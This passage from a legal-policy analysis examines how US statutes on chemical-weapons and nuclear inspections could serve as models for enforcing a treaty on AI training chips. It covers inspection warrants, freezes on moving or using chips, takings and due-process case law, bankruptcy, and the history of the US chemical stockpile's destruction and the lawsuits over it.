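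Section 305 of the 1998 Act sets out how the government gets a warrant to inspect a chemical site. The Senate had insisted on warrants when it approved the Convention in April 1997, as its resolution on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site shows. Senators would probably demand the same of a chip treaty.

A routine inspection begins when the OPCW tells the United States which plant it wants to visit. The State Department must send the owner written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that, explaining why the OPCW chose the plant and naming the inspectors. The government then asks for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". Under BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the owner has four hours to answer.

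If the owner refuses, the government applies to a judge for a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without the owner present. An official swears an affidavit covering eight points listed in the U.S. Code. If it covers them all, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant, which leaves little room to refuse merely because the inspection seems unwise. The judge must still check that the site was chosen neutrally. This is easy for the least sensitive plants because the OPCW picks them at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site.

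Refusing consent is not an offence. Section 306 forbids wilfully obstructing an inspection "authorized by" the Act, which most naturally means one carried out with consent or under a warrant.

The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice before reaching a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours' notice for Schedule 3. If the State Department uses its full six hours and the owner uses all four, 38 or 110 hours remain to get a warrant. There might be much less time before a chip inspection. The draft agreement suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. It does not require entry that quickly, but if inspectors gave notice only on landing, a judge might have two hours to issue a warrant. Australia's chemical weapons statute provides for telephone warrants (Australian Government, 2014). American judges can already issue criminal warrants by telephone,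 and Congress could expressly allow the same for chip inspections.

The order of these steps is a bigger problem than the number of hours. Section 305 requires the government to notify the owner before applying for a warrant, so the owner always has warning. This matters more for chips than for a chemical plant, because an owner can't move a plant overnight but can move three servers in a van. *Barlow's* lets the government get a warrant before notifying the owner, and a chip statute should allow this wherever BIS suspects concealment.

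The 1998 Act provides little evidence of how often owners refuse inspections. Congress required the President to report each year on the number and cost of inspections and on any inspectors the United States had barred, but did not require him to count refusals or warrants. The Court in *Barlow's* expected most businesses to consent. Chip owners would have more reason to refuse, because an inspection might lead to an order to send their servers away.

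Section 302 provides for facility agreements, which the United States negotiates with the OPCW for individual plants. Each one lists the areas, computers and records that inspectors may see and those they may not. The owner can help prepare the agreement and keeps the right to refuse entry. Similar agreements would suit large data centres, where they could set camera positions and keep inspectors away from racks used for government work. BIS probably could not negotiate hundreds of agreements in 120 days, so it should publish a standard one that applies until a site has its own.

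The Act's cap of 20 routine inspections a year comes from the Convention and would not fit the draft agreement, whose Article VII requires continuous verification at declared sites. Continuous verification would also be hard to base on warrants, since each warrant under the 1998 Act has a start date and an end date. Congress could instead make permanent monitoring a condition of a licence to operate a declared facility. It would then have to leave section 102 of the 1998 Act out of the new law, because that section bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right in return for a federal benefit.

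### Challenge inspections and the five-day limit

Under the Convention, any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, declared or not. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules for these challenge inspections. The host government must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. It may therefore have only five days between the notice and the deadline for entry.

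If the owner refuses, section 305 requires a criminal search warrant, which needs probable cause to believe that someone has violated the Act. BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* again gives the owner four hours to consent before BIS helps the Justice Department apply to a judge for the warrant.

The government could find a judge within five days but might not be able to assemble the evidence for a warrant in that time. Most of the evidence would have to come from the accusing country, which might have obtained it by intercepting a telephone call or recruiting an employee and would not want to explain this to an American court. If China asked to inspect a warehouse in Nevada because of its unusual electricity use, a judge could properly refuse the warrant, since the warehouse might be mining bitcoin. The treaty deadline would then pass without an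 inspection.

The Convention partly addresses this problem. A country must give the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on searches, and must try to resolve the suspicion by other means if it cannot give full access. But section 305 may require more than the Constitution does, because *Barlow's* allows an inspection warrant based on specific evidence of a violation, without probable cause in the criminal sense. Another country could therefore argue that Congress, not the Constitution, had kept inspectors out. The United States would reply that a search aimed mainly at finding evidence of a crime needs a criminal warrant, and that possessing a chemical weapon is a serious crime.

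The criminal-warrant clause had not really been tested by 2021, because no country had requested a challenge inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations but had never asked for such an inspection.

The draft agreement adds a political check by requiring its Executive Council to approve challenge inspections by consensus. American officials could therefore block a weak request before it reached a judge, though China could also block an American request. For requests that both countries approved, Congress could authorize an administrative warrant limited to counting chips and reading serial numbers. Prosecutors would still need a criminal warrant to search for evidence.

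### What Congress changed in 2006

The 2006 law on the nuclear Additional Protocol is a closer model for chip inspections. As before, owners may refuse entry for any reason, and the government applies to a judge without the owner taking part. But the law provides only for administrative warrants, even when the IAEA doubts a company's report. Under the U.S. Code, the affidavit must show one of two things. The first is that the site was chosen under a neutral plan. The second is that there is probable cause, based on specific evidence, to think that a required report is wrong or incomplete and that the site contains evidence of this. A distributor's record of selling 24 chips to a company that declared only eight would fit the second ground well.

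The 2006 law also covers cases where the IAEA gives two hours' notice or less, typically because its inspectors are already on the site and want to see another building. Officials may then enter without consent or a warrant "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". The clause lets the government use any exception to the warrant requirement that courts recognise, but it doesn't create a new one. A similar clause in a chip law would be useful at large declared data centres if judges came to treat them as closely regulated, but it would do little to get inspectors into a university laboratory.

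### An affidavit for a chip site

A chip statute could adapt the eight paragraphs of the 1998 affidavit and add a ninth on what inspectors may collect, based on the 2006 law.

| Paragraph | What the official would swear |
|---|---|
| A. Treaty | The chip treaty is in force for the United States |
| B. Coverage | The site has declared a covered cluster, or specific records indicate that it holds one |
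| C. Purpose | Inspectors will count the chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration, and check seals, cameras and network connections |
| D. Places and things | The warrant covers named server rooms, storerooms and loading docks, and purchase and shipping records |
| E. Frequency | The site has had a stated number of inspections in the past year, and BIS needs another for a stated reason |
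| F. Selection | BIS chose the site at random, because it inspects every site of that size, or because records conflict |
| G. Dates | The inspection will start no earlier and finish no later than stated times |
| H. Duration | The visit will not exceed the treaty's time limit unless the owner agrees |
| I. Collection | Inspectors will take away only counts, serial numbers and photographs that an American official has reviewed |

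Paragraph B needs the most careful wording. If the official had to swear that the site held a covered cluster, the government would have to prove in advance what the inspection was meant to find out. Sales records should be enough, although a judge might reasonably want to know whether BIS had asked the buyer about a resale.

Paragraph D should name each tenant in a shared building. The Supreme Court held in *Chapman v. United States* (1961) that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's house, and a court might well treat a locked cage of servers the same way. A single warrant could cover all ten companies in the shared data centre described earlier, which would be much quicker than asking each company for consent.

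### Model weights, customer data and foreign inspectors

AI companies would worry most about their model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Inspectors can count chips without seeing the weights. The simplest method that Scher and Thiergart describe is to visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. The Convention lets countries cover sensitive equipment and log off computers during challenge inspections, and chip owners could do the same.

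Checking what the chips are doing is more intrusive. One method in the draft agreement is to rerun some of an owner's declared work and check that the results match, which could expose model weights and training data. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that both sides trust, which they acknowledge would be difficult to arrange. The 1998 Act bans sending samples abroad, as the Senate had also demanded. A similar rule for data would keep reruns of American work in the United States, and China would presumably want to keep reruns of its own work in China.

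Under the draft agreement, inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the site of a monitored training run, but the Technical Body may ask the government for copies of the model, including the finished version. A complete ban on sharing weights would therefore breach the agreement, though Congress could protect weights in all other cases.

The 1998 Act excludes pricing, personnel and research data, among other categories, from inspections unless the Convention requires access. The words "research data" would be a mistake in a chip statute, because an AI laboratory could apply them to nearly all its records. Congress should instead list weights, source code, training data and customers' files. Customers need this protection because the company that consents to an inspection may be only their cloud provider. (Compensation for leaked secrets is a separate question.)

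The draft agreement requires both Chinese and American inspectors to approve larger training runs in person. The 2006 law bars inspectors who are nationals of countries that the State Department lists as supporting terrorism, but a similar ban on Chinese nationals would immediately put the United States in breach of the agreement. The 1998 Act has a more suitable rule. It lets the President object to individual inspectors, for reasons that include national security or "economic well-being", and prevents courts from reviewing the decision.

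Export law could also keep foreign inspectors out. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States may count as an export that needs a licence. Even when a chemical company consents to an inspection, BIS does not let the inspectors see technology on the military export list without government permission. A chip statute should authorise inspectors to see whatever they need to identify and count the hardware, or owners could cite export law to refuse them access.

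Section 307 of the 1998 Act lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds without offering an alternative. Yet a British official who had studied practice inspections at government sites told Tucker's workshop that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided". The draft agreement allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Congress could let the President limit an inspection but require a substitute, such as more automated monitoring. Writing the power into the treaty, as the Additional Protocol's negotiators did, would be safer still, because a president could then use it without breaching the treaty.

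## Orders freezing chips before they are moved

Inspectors would need weeks or months to visit every declared site, and the chips have to be there when they arrive. Until then, a standstill order would ban selling or moving the chips, and sometimes using them. The owner keeps title and possession, whereas the government takes possession in a seizure and title in a forfeiture. A permanent ban on use also leaves the chips with the owner, but it has no end date, so a court is more likely to treat it as a taking.

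An agency can also issue a standstill order more quickly than it can seize chips. The Congressional Research Service (2014) notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can detain goods on its own authority but must go to court to seize them or obtain an injunction.

### What owners could do in 120 days

Article V binds only governments, so without a domestic freeze the Boston biotechnology firm could lawfully sell a server the day before inspectors arrived. A less scrupulous owner could ship its chips abroad.

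Owners could also use the chips intensively before monitoring began. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's upper training limit in just over a day, so their owner could complete about a hundred such runs in 120 days. The runs would breach the treaty, but the government might not find out until the models had been trained.

Land regulators face a similar rush when they announce that stricter rules are coming. California and Nevada halted some building around Lake Tahoe in 1980 while a regional agency prepared a plan, because new construction might have used up the area's remaining capacity before the plan was ready.

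### Three grades of freeze

| Grade | What the owner may not do | Effect on a running cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | Sell, lease out or pledge the chips | Customers notice nothing, but the company cannot borrow against the hardware |
| No relocation | Take the chips out of the building | Service continues, but broken servers cannot go away for repair |
| No use | Run the chips | Service stops and customers leave |

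For the first grade, the statute would have to define a transfer of chips so that it excludes leasing computing time, which cloud companies do routinely.

A ban on use would cost far more than the other two. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a 10,000-chip data centre would lose $480,000 a day, or nearly $58 million over 120 days. The Boston firm would pay about $138,000 to rent replacements for its 24 chips over the same period, almost a fifth of what its servers cost. A ban on use would also go further than the draft agreement, which lets people keep running today's AI models. For most sites, it would be enough to ban new training runs above the draft's lower limit of 10²² operations until inspectors arrive. BIS would have to rely on the owner's logs to check compliance.

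American law already has freezes of different strengths. The U.S. Code lets inspectors detain egg products for up to 20 days, during which nobody may move them. The Code's pesticide section, *Stop sale, use, removal, and seizure*, goes further by letting the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order anyone who owns, controls or has custody of a pesticide to stop selling, using or moving it. The EPA may issue the order if it has reason to believe that the product breaks the law, or if it has cancelled the product's registration. The second ground is a good precedent for chips because it covers a shop that did nothing wrong, having bought the pesticide while it was registered.

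### When the hearing can come afterwards

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process, which ordinarily requires some kind of hearing first. For chips, an advance hearing would give the owner time to move them. The test for whether a hearing can wait comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials decided from medical reports that he had recovered. The Court weighed three factors:

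- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much further safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

It held that officials could stop the payments before a full hearing, even though a final decision took more than a year. It reasoned that medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, that Eldridge could reply in writing beforehand, and that anyone who eventually won would receive all the missed payments.

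A freeze on selling or moving chips should pass this test easily. The owner loses little, and serial numbers and sales records are at least as reliable as medical reports. A ban on use is harder to defend, because a cloud company that won its hearing would not get back its lost customers, and it would recover its lost revenue only if Congress agreed to pay.

In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning, partly because somebody could have sailed it away. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), it generally required notice and a hearing before the government seized a house, which cannot be moved. Chips are more like the yacht because they can be moved, but that justifies only an immediate ban on moving or selling them. To switch them off without a hearing, the government would need to show that using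 them was dangerous.

The U.S. government could try to rely on a coal-mining case to defend freezing chips without a prior hearing. After a dam of mining waste collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, in 1972 and killed 124 people, Congress required federal officials to order a halt to mining that posed an immediate danger to the public. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld issuing these orders without a prior hearing because the law set specific criteria and gave operators prompt review. Officials had wrongly issued three orders against one company, but the Court took their reversal on appeal as evidence that the review worked. It added that a pattern of abuse might have led to a different result.

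A data centre in the middle of a prohibited training run might meet such a standard, but three servers used to design medicines would not. A blanket ban on use would therefore be much more vulnerable to challenge than a ban limited to sites where BIS had evidence of dangerous training.

How soon the later hearing must follow depends partly on whether an independent body has already checked the facts. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), regulators had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The law allowed 30 days for a hearing and another 60 for a decision. The Court unanimously accepted this, partly because the grand jury had independently found probable cause. BIS would have no such finding behind its orders, so it should plan to hold the hearing within days rather than months.

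### When a freeze becomes a taking

An owner who received a fair hearing might still claim compensation for the time the chips stood idle. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). From August 1981 to April 1984, two successive moratoria stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land around Lake Tahoe. Owners argued that a ban on all economic use, however short, was automatically a taking. The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three.

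The majority held that courts must consider all the circumstances, including the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the length of the freeze. It left open whether a 32-month freeze could require compensation, because the owners had argued only for an automatic rule and had not asked the Court to weigh the circumstances. The majority also said any moratorium longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

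Part of the reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra* does not apply well to chips. The Court said that land recovers its value when a temporary ban ends, and the trial court had found that buyers around the lake typically waited 25 years before building. Chips, however, lose value while they sit idle. If a server has a useful life of five years, a 32-month ban on use would take up more than half of it, and a 120-day ban about 7 percent. A court could therefore follow *Tahoe-Sierra* and still order compensation for a freeze on chips much shorter than 32 months.

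A ban on transferring chips is less likely to count as a taking than storing frozen chips in a government warehouse. The Court cited its earlier decision in *Andrus v. Allard*, which found no taking in a ban on selling eagle feathers because owners could still keep and use them. But the majority said that the government must pay whenever it physically takes possession of property. Food detention orders can require removal to a secure facility, but a chip statute should instead let the owner keep the chips under seal.

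Chief Justice Rehnquist's dissent would worry an agency that expected delays, because he included the time when a court order blocked the planning agency's 1984 plan. He therefore counted almost six years without building, ending in 1987, and compared the ban to a government lease, for which owners must receive rent. The majority considered only the 32 months. It also left open whether a series of moratoria should count as one, so BIS could not safely assume that a court would count each renewal separately.

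### Time limits in existing laws

| Freeze | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|
| FDA detention of food, drugs or devices | 20 days, or 30 if needed | Decision within 5 days of an appeal |
| Mining stop order | 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing | Reply to a request for relief within 5 days |
| Foreign-investment review | Up to about 120 days, including the president's decision | Narrow court review |
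| Restraining order before indictment | Initially 14 days without notice, or 90 after a hearing | A judge decides |
| Pesticide stop order | None in the statute | The recipient can sue |

The FDA's detention power is the best procedural model. A senior official must approve each detention, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law. An FDA manual requires a hearing on detained food within two days of an appeal. If the official in charge does not decide the appeal within five days, the detention ends automatically. Congress made food easier to detain in 2011. Before then, the FDA needed credible evidence that food seriously threatened health, but it now needs only "reason to believe" that the food is adulterated or misbranded, according to statutory notes on CustomsMobile.

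Congress extended this power to drugs in July 2012 but required the FDA to write rules first. A year later, the FDA (2013) was still proposing them. To avoid a similar delay, the power to freeze chips should take effect without waiting for regulations.

When BIS freezes an owner's chips, it should send the owner the sales record or inspection report behind the order, leaving out only what is classified. The precedent comes from foreign-investment review, where the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can suspend a purchase while it looks for security risks. In 2012 the committee ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to stop building wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence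 and let it reply.

### Owners who go bankrupt

Loans against chips can be large. In 2023, the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against Nvidia chips. If a freeze pushed such a borrower into bankruptcy, BIS would have to deal with the automatic stay, which normally halts claims against a bankrupt debtor.

Before the 1998 Act, the exception for regulators let them continue lawsuits and enforce non-monetary judgments. In section 603, the U.S. Congress extended it to taking possession or control of the debtor's property. The exception covers any government body enforcing its "police and regulatory power", not only those that regulate chemicals, so BIS could already use it against a bankrupt chip owner. BIS still could not use it to collect a fine or a storage bill and would have to claim the money alongside other creditors.

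Congress would need to change the section to cover chips. It protects international bodies only when they act under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so Congress would have to add the Coalition Technical Body. Otherwise a bankruptcy trustee, who manages the debtor's property for its creditors, might argue that the Technical Body violated the stay by refusing to approve a sale. The exception also refers to "an action or proceeding", and a freeze imposed directly by statute may not count as either.

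Section 603 also does not require anyone to keep the chips where they are. A bankruptcy trustee would want to sell them, and a lender might ask the court for permission to repossess them. The freeze should therefore bind trustees, lenders and buyers as well as the original owner. It should also stop a trustee from abandoning chips that nobody can sell. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the Supreme Court barred a trustee from abandoning property contaminated with toxic waste in violation of laws protecting the public, but a judge might not consider an idle server comparable.

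### Freezing by statute or by individual order

Congress could freeze every covered cluster by statute, or it could let BIS issue an order to each owner. A statutory freeze would start everywhere on the same date and bind owners BIS had not yet found. It would also avoid many individual hearings, since the Supreme Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that a general rule affecting many people alike does not require a hearing for each of them. *Mallen* quotes an earlier trial court's suggestion that an automatic suspension might need no hearing, because officials would have nothing to decide. The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority also thought a general moratorium was less likely to single out owners unfairly.

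Individual orders are easier to tailor, but they are slow when there are many targets. The EPA lists three pesticide stop orders against Amazon, from August 2015, January 2016 and June 2019. Recipients can also object that an agency has acted as both accuser and judge. In a Supreme Court brief supporting an Idaho couple in *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that EPA orders leave companies no real choice but to comply and that nothing justifies delaying court review except in emergencies. The Court unanimously let the couple challenge their order immediately.

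The main drawback of a statutory freeze is that a single lawsuit could suspend all of it. Coal operators sued over the mining law in October 1978. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus* (1979) records that a Virginia judge temporarily blocked much of the law the following February, partly because he thought stop orders without a prior hearing denied due process. The Supreme Court kept the judge's final ruling from taking effect during the appeal, but did not reject his view until June 1981, in *Hodel*. A chip agency would need a similar stay much sooner, because an owner could export its servers during even a brief gap in the freeze.

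People who had never heard of a statutory freeze might also violate it, and the debate in Congress would give other owners plenty of time to sell their chips first. To discourage this, Congress could require owners to declare every chip they held on the day the bill was introduced and say what had happened to any they no longer had. The requirement would not punish sales that were lawful at the time, though an owner might invoke the privilege against self-incrimination if the answer would reveal an illegal export.

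A statute should ban everyone from transferring or relocating chips, because those bans burden owners little and are useless if they come late. BIS should ban the use of chips only by individual order, after looking at how the site is using them.

### A possible clause

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Bans on transfer and relocation begin when the treaty takes effect; a ban on use requires specific reason to believe that prohibited training is under way or imminent |
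| Approval | A senior BIS official signs each ban on use and gives written reasons |
| Length | Bans on transfer and relocation end at inspection or collection, or after 120 days; a ban on use lasts 30 days |
| Renewal | 30 days at a time, with new reasons, up to 180 days in total for any freeze |
| Exemptions | Hospitals and emergency services may keep using the chips they depend on; owners may move chips to escape fire or flood |
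| Hearing | Within 2 days of a request, with a decision within 5 |

The 180-day limit includes all renewals and is well below the one-year mark at which *Tahoe-Sierra* suggests more scepticism. As with failures to declare, criminal penalties should apply only to wilful violations.

The exemption for hospitals has to cover the chips they rely on as well as the chips they own, since a hospital's scan-reading software may run in a cloud company's data centre. BIS could let the company keep running that software while the rest of the site stays idle. For fires and floods, the clause could follow the draft agreement, which allows emergency transfers if the government reports them as soon as practicable. Owners might have 24 hours to tell BIS where they moved the chips.

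Congress should copy only part of the FDA's automatic release. Hundreds of owners might appeal in the first week, and BIS would probably miss some deadlines. If it did, the ban on use should lapse, but the bans on transfer and relocation should continue until BIS decides the appeal. An owner can wait a few more days to sell a server, but BIS may be unable to recover one that has left the country.

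## Mandates to surrender, move and destroy, and environmental lawsuits

A freeze only keeps the chips where they are. To carry out Article V, BIS would then have to order each owner to do one of four things: accept monitoring on site, move the chips but keep title, transfer title to the government, or destroy the chips. If the statute called all of these "surrender", owners, lenders and judges would not know which one the government meant.

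### What each command must specify

| Command | Deadline | Custody records | Who bears a loss | Method | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept monitoring | Date by which the owner admits installers | Serial numbers at the start and after each repair | Owner, except for damage inspectors cause | Type and position of seals and cameras | Certificate that the site is a declared facility |
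| Move, keep title | Collection date and latest arrival date | Signature and serial-number check at every handover | Government, until the owner can use the chips again | Carrier, packing and destination | Receipt from the new site and a working test |
| Transfer title | Exact moment title passes | Serial numbers and any loans secured on the chips | Government, once title passes | Statute, order or signed transfer | Entry in a title register, with notice to lenders |
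| Destroy | Date when inspectors will attend | Serial-number check just before destruction | Government, from collection | Shredding to a stated particle size | Certificate signed by inspectors |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues settles only a few of these points. It lets the Technical Body demand chain-of-custody records for transfers and requires a certificate for every destruction, but it leaves the approved methods to an unwritten annex. It does not cover who pays if a lorry carrying the Boston firm's $750,000 of servers overturns. Without a rule, the firm would have to pursue the carrier for the money. An owner who might lose both the chips and their value in transit has good reason to resist the move.

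A lorry carrying 24 H100s is a covered cluster outside a declared facility, so its driver might be breaking the law. The 1998 Act, in the text published as *General Provisions*, exempts people whom the government has authorised to hold a chemical weapon until its destruction. Carriers, warehouses and shredding companies would need the same protection. The Act also makes convicted offenders pay for storing, transporting and destroying what the government seized from them. Congress should not copy that rule for owners who bought their chips lawfully.

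Timing is tight even if everyone cooperates. With 14 days' notice for each transfer, the government would have to give its last notice by day 106 to finish by day 120. The Technical Body can also tell a country to consolidate its chips into even fewer facilities, so the Boston firm might have to move its servers twice. The statute should require the government to pay for both moves.

Under the current draft, most owners would never receive the third or fourth command. The government would need title only if it chose to buy the chips or to take ownership of them by law, as Congress did with plutonium in 1946. Owners of destroyed chips would need their own copy of the certificate, because uncertified chips still count towards a cluster.

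### The chemical stockpile: due in 1994, finished in 2023

The destruction of the military's chemical weapons is the best American evidence of how long a destruction mandate can take. In November 1985 Congress ordered the Defense Department to destroy the stockpile, about 31,500 tons of nerve and blister agents, by 30 September 1994. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last munition on 7 July 2023, almost 29 years late. The government owned the weapons, so none of the delay came from disputes with private owners.

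The notes in the U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* record how the deadline moved.

| Year of change | Source | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Congress | 30 April 1997 |
| 1991 | Congress | 31 July 1999 |
| 1992 | Congress | 31 December 2004 |
| 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention | 29 April 2007 |
| 2006 | Extension under the Convention | 29 April 2012 |
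| 2007 | Congress | 31 December 2017 |
| 2015 | Congress | 31 December 2023 |

In April 2006 the defense secretary told Congress that the United States would miss even the extended treaty deadline of 2012, and it did. Congress could not change the Convention's deadline, although it was free to change the one it had set itself.

In the same section of the Code, Congress also barred the Defense Department from starting destruction at a site until it has the measures required by its hazardous-waste and air permits, as approved by state regulators. A state that disliked the plan could therefore slow the programme down without going to court.

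### The lawsuits

Opponents sued repeatedly, and they nearly always lost. The first important case involved roughly 100,000 rounds of nerve gas that the Army kept in West Germany. President George H. W. Bush had promised to remove them by the end of 1990 and send them to Johnston Atoll, a US island in the Pacific with a prototype incinerator. The Army began moving them on 26 July 1990. Greenpeace sued on 1 August, relying on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them.

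Judge David Ezra refused a temporary order eight days later and then a preliminary injunction. He gave weight to the promise to Germany, reasoning that "the essence of the President's commitment is timing" (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Greenpeace USA v. Stone*, 1990). By February 1991 the munitions were on the atoll and the appeal was moot, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Greenpeace, U.S.A. v. Stone* (1991). The case seems to have delayed the Army little, if at all.

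A chip agency could cite Ezra's reasoning, but only with care. He held that NEPA did not govern the movement of weapons inside Germany, and he limited the decision to its unusual facts. A convoy from Boston to a data centre in Virginia, by contrast, would travel entirely within the United States.

The longest fight was over Tooele, Utah, which held 44 percent of the stockpile. The Chemical Weapons Working Group, a coalition opposed to incineration, sued with others on 10 May 1996, before the Army had burned any agent in its new Tooele incinerator. The plaintiffs argued that the incinerator would release dioxins, which are toxic by-products of burning, and that the Army had ignored safer methods. Judge Tena Campbell heard evidence over several days and denied an injunction on 13 August. The incinerator began burning agent nine days later, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Weapons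 Working Group v. Department of the Army* (1996) records.

Campbell's main reason was that waiting was also dangerous. About 1,000 of the rockets at Tooele were leaking. According to the Army's analysis, cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Chemical Weapons v. US Dept. of Army* (1996), 11 days of storage carried the same risk of deaths as the plant's entire operating life of about six years. An appeals court upheld her decision in April 1997. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Weapons Working Group v. Department of the Army* (1997) adds that the Army's statutory duty to provide "maximum protection" did not give private groups a right to sue. Campbell rejected another challenge in 1997 and a third in 2000, according to the Department of Justice.

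In Alabama, a federal judge refused in August 2003 to block the incinerator at Anniston, and the Army began burning chemical weapons there the next day. In a much longer case in Oregon, opponents challenged the state's 1997 permit for the Umatilla incinerator in state court and were still litigating after the plant started in September 2004. The plant finished its work in 2011.

Colorado, by contrast, went to court because it thought the Army was too slow. The state classified the mustard-gas shells at Pueblo as hazardous waste, banned their storage and asked for enforceable deadlines leading to destruction by 2017. In *Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment v. United States* (2012), the Tenth Circuit held that federal law overrode the state's ban because Congress had kept control of the timetable. Congress had not said so expressly, and the dispute took seven years to resolve.

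The lawsuits probably caused some delay that does not appear in the court orders. In Utah, for example, the Army produced an 84-page report on dioxins and alternative methods during the case. But no judge in these cases ordered the Army to stop moving or burning weapons.

### Where the time went

| Cause | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Judges refused to halt work in Germany, Utah and Alabama | Days or weeks at most |
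| Permits | Tooele needed state and federal approvals and test burns | Three years from finished plant to first burning, partly for equipment tests |
| Technology | The Johnston Atoll prototype had technical and staffing problems | At least 9.5 months, while mainland plants waited for its results |
| Politics | Congress stopped planning for incinerators in Kentucky and Colorado | Probably a decade or more at those sites |
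| Cost | The Defense Department redesigned the Colorado plant to save money | Months of halted work, then a smaller plant |

These delays overlapped, so they cannot be added together. The 9.5-month figure comes from *Chemical Weapons* (1990) by GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress. By 2003 the estimated cost had risen from $15 billion to more than $24 billion, and the Army had destroyed about 26 percent of the stockpile. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2003) attributed the latest delays to plant safety, environmental permits, local worries about emergency plans and budget shortfalls. Its summary of the causes does not mention court orders.

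Two decisions by Congress delayed the schedule much more than any lawsuit did. In 1994 Congress banned the Defense Department from moving chemical munitions out of the state where they were stored. The ban protected people along the route, but it meant every site needed its own plant. Kentucky had only 523 tons, less than 2 percent of the stockpile, and could not send them to an incinerator elsewhere.

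In 1996 Congress responded to local opposition by telling the department to look for alternatives to incineration in Kentucky and Colorado. The department eventually chose neutralisation, which breaks down the agent with chemicals. Construction of the Colorado plant began in 2004, and Kentucky did not start destroying weapons until 2019. Utah had finished destroying its 13,616 tons in January 2012.

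Opponents of incineration therefore lost in court but won in Congress. GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997) had concluded that the schedule depended largely on whether states and local communities accepted the disposal method. Ignoring these groups early on did not obviously save time. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Destruction* (1992) noted that the Army began preliminary construction at Anniston before asking for public comments. The plant did not burn its first weapons until more than a decade later.

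### Shredding is easy, but electricity is scarce

Chips, unlike some chemical weapons, cannot leak nerve gas, and recycling companies already shred circuit boards. Federal hazardous-waste rules exclude shredded boards on their way to recycling, as long as the recycler stores them properly and removes certain batteries and mercury parts. But the draft agreement bans unauthorised salvage. If that ban covered recovering copper and gold from the fragments, the boards could not be recycled and might count as hazardous waste. The annex on destruction should therefore expressly allow metal recovery. Destruction would then probably depend more on the supply of inspectors than of shredders.

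Moving working chips is harder, because they need a data centre with enough power to run them. An H100 needs about one kilowatt, so a site that received 100,000 of them from small owners would need roughly 100 megawatts, and a new grid connection of that size can take years. Scher and colleagues accept that governments might have to build more data-centre capacity before they could finish consolidation.

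Building the facility in time is possible but could lead to a dispute over permits. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis, by its own account in 122 days. It relied partly on gas turbines that had no air permits, which the company said it did not need. Residents and civil rights groups objected to the pollution, and the county did not grant a permit, for 15 turbines, until July 2025. A government facility that ran turbines without permits would face similar objections from its neighbours, and its lawyers could not argue, as the Army's did in Utah, that leaving the hardware where it was might kill people within days.

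BIS could avoid much of this by separating collection from reconnection. Chips that are switched off can be kept in a secure warehouse without a large power supply, so the government could meet the treaty deadline and reconnect them later. Owners would lose the use of their hardware in the meantime, which would strengthen their claim for compensation. As a substitute, BIS could rent them equivalent capacity in data centres already under monitoring. The Boston firm would hardly care which 24 H100s ran its software, as long as they were as fast and its data stayed private.

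### What *Seven County* changed

NEPA could still delay a consolidation programme, especially if BIS paid for new data centres. Since 2023, agencies have generally had one year to complete a short environmental assessment and two years to complete a full environmental impact statement, both much longer than 120 days.

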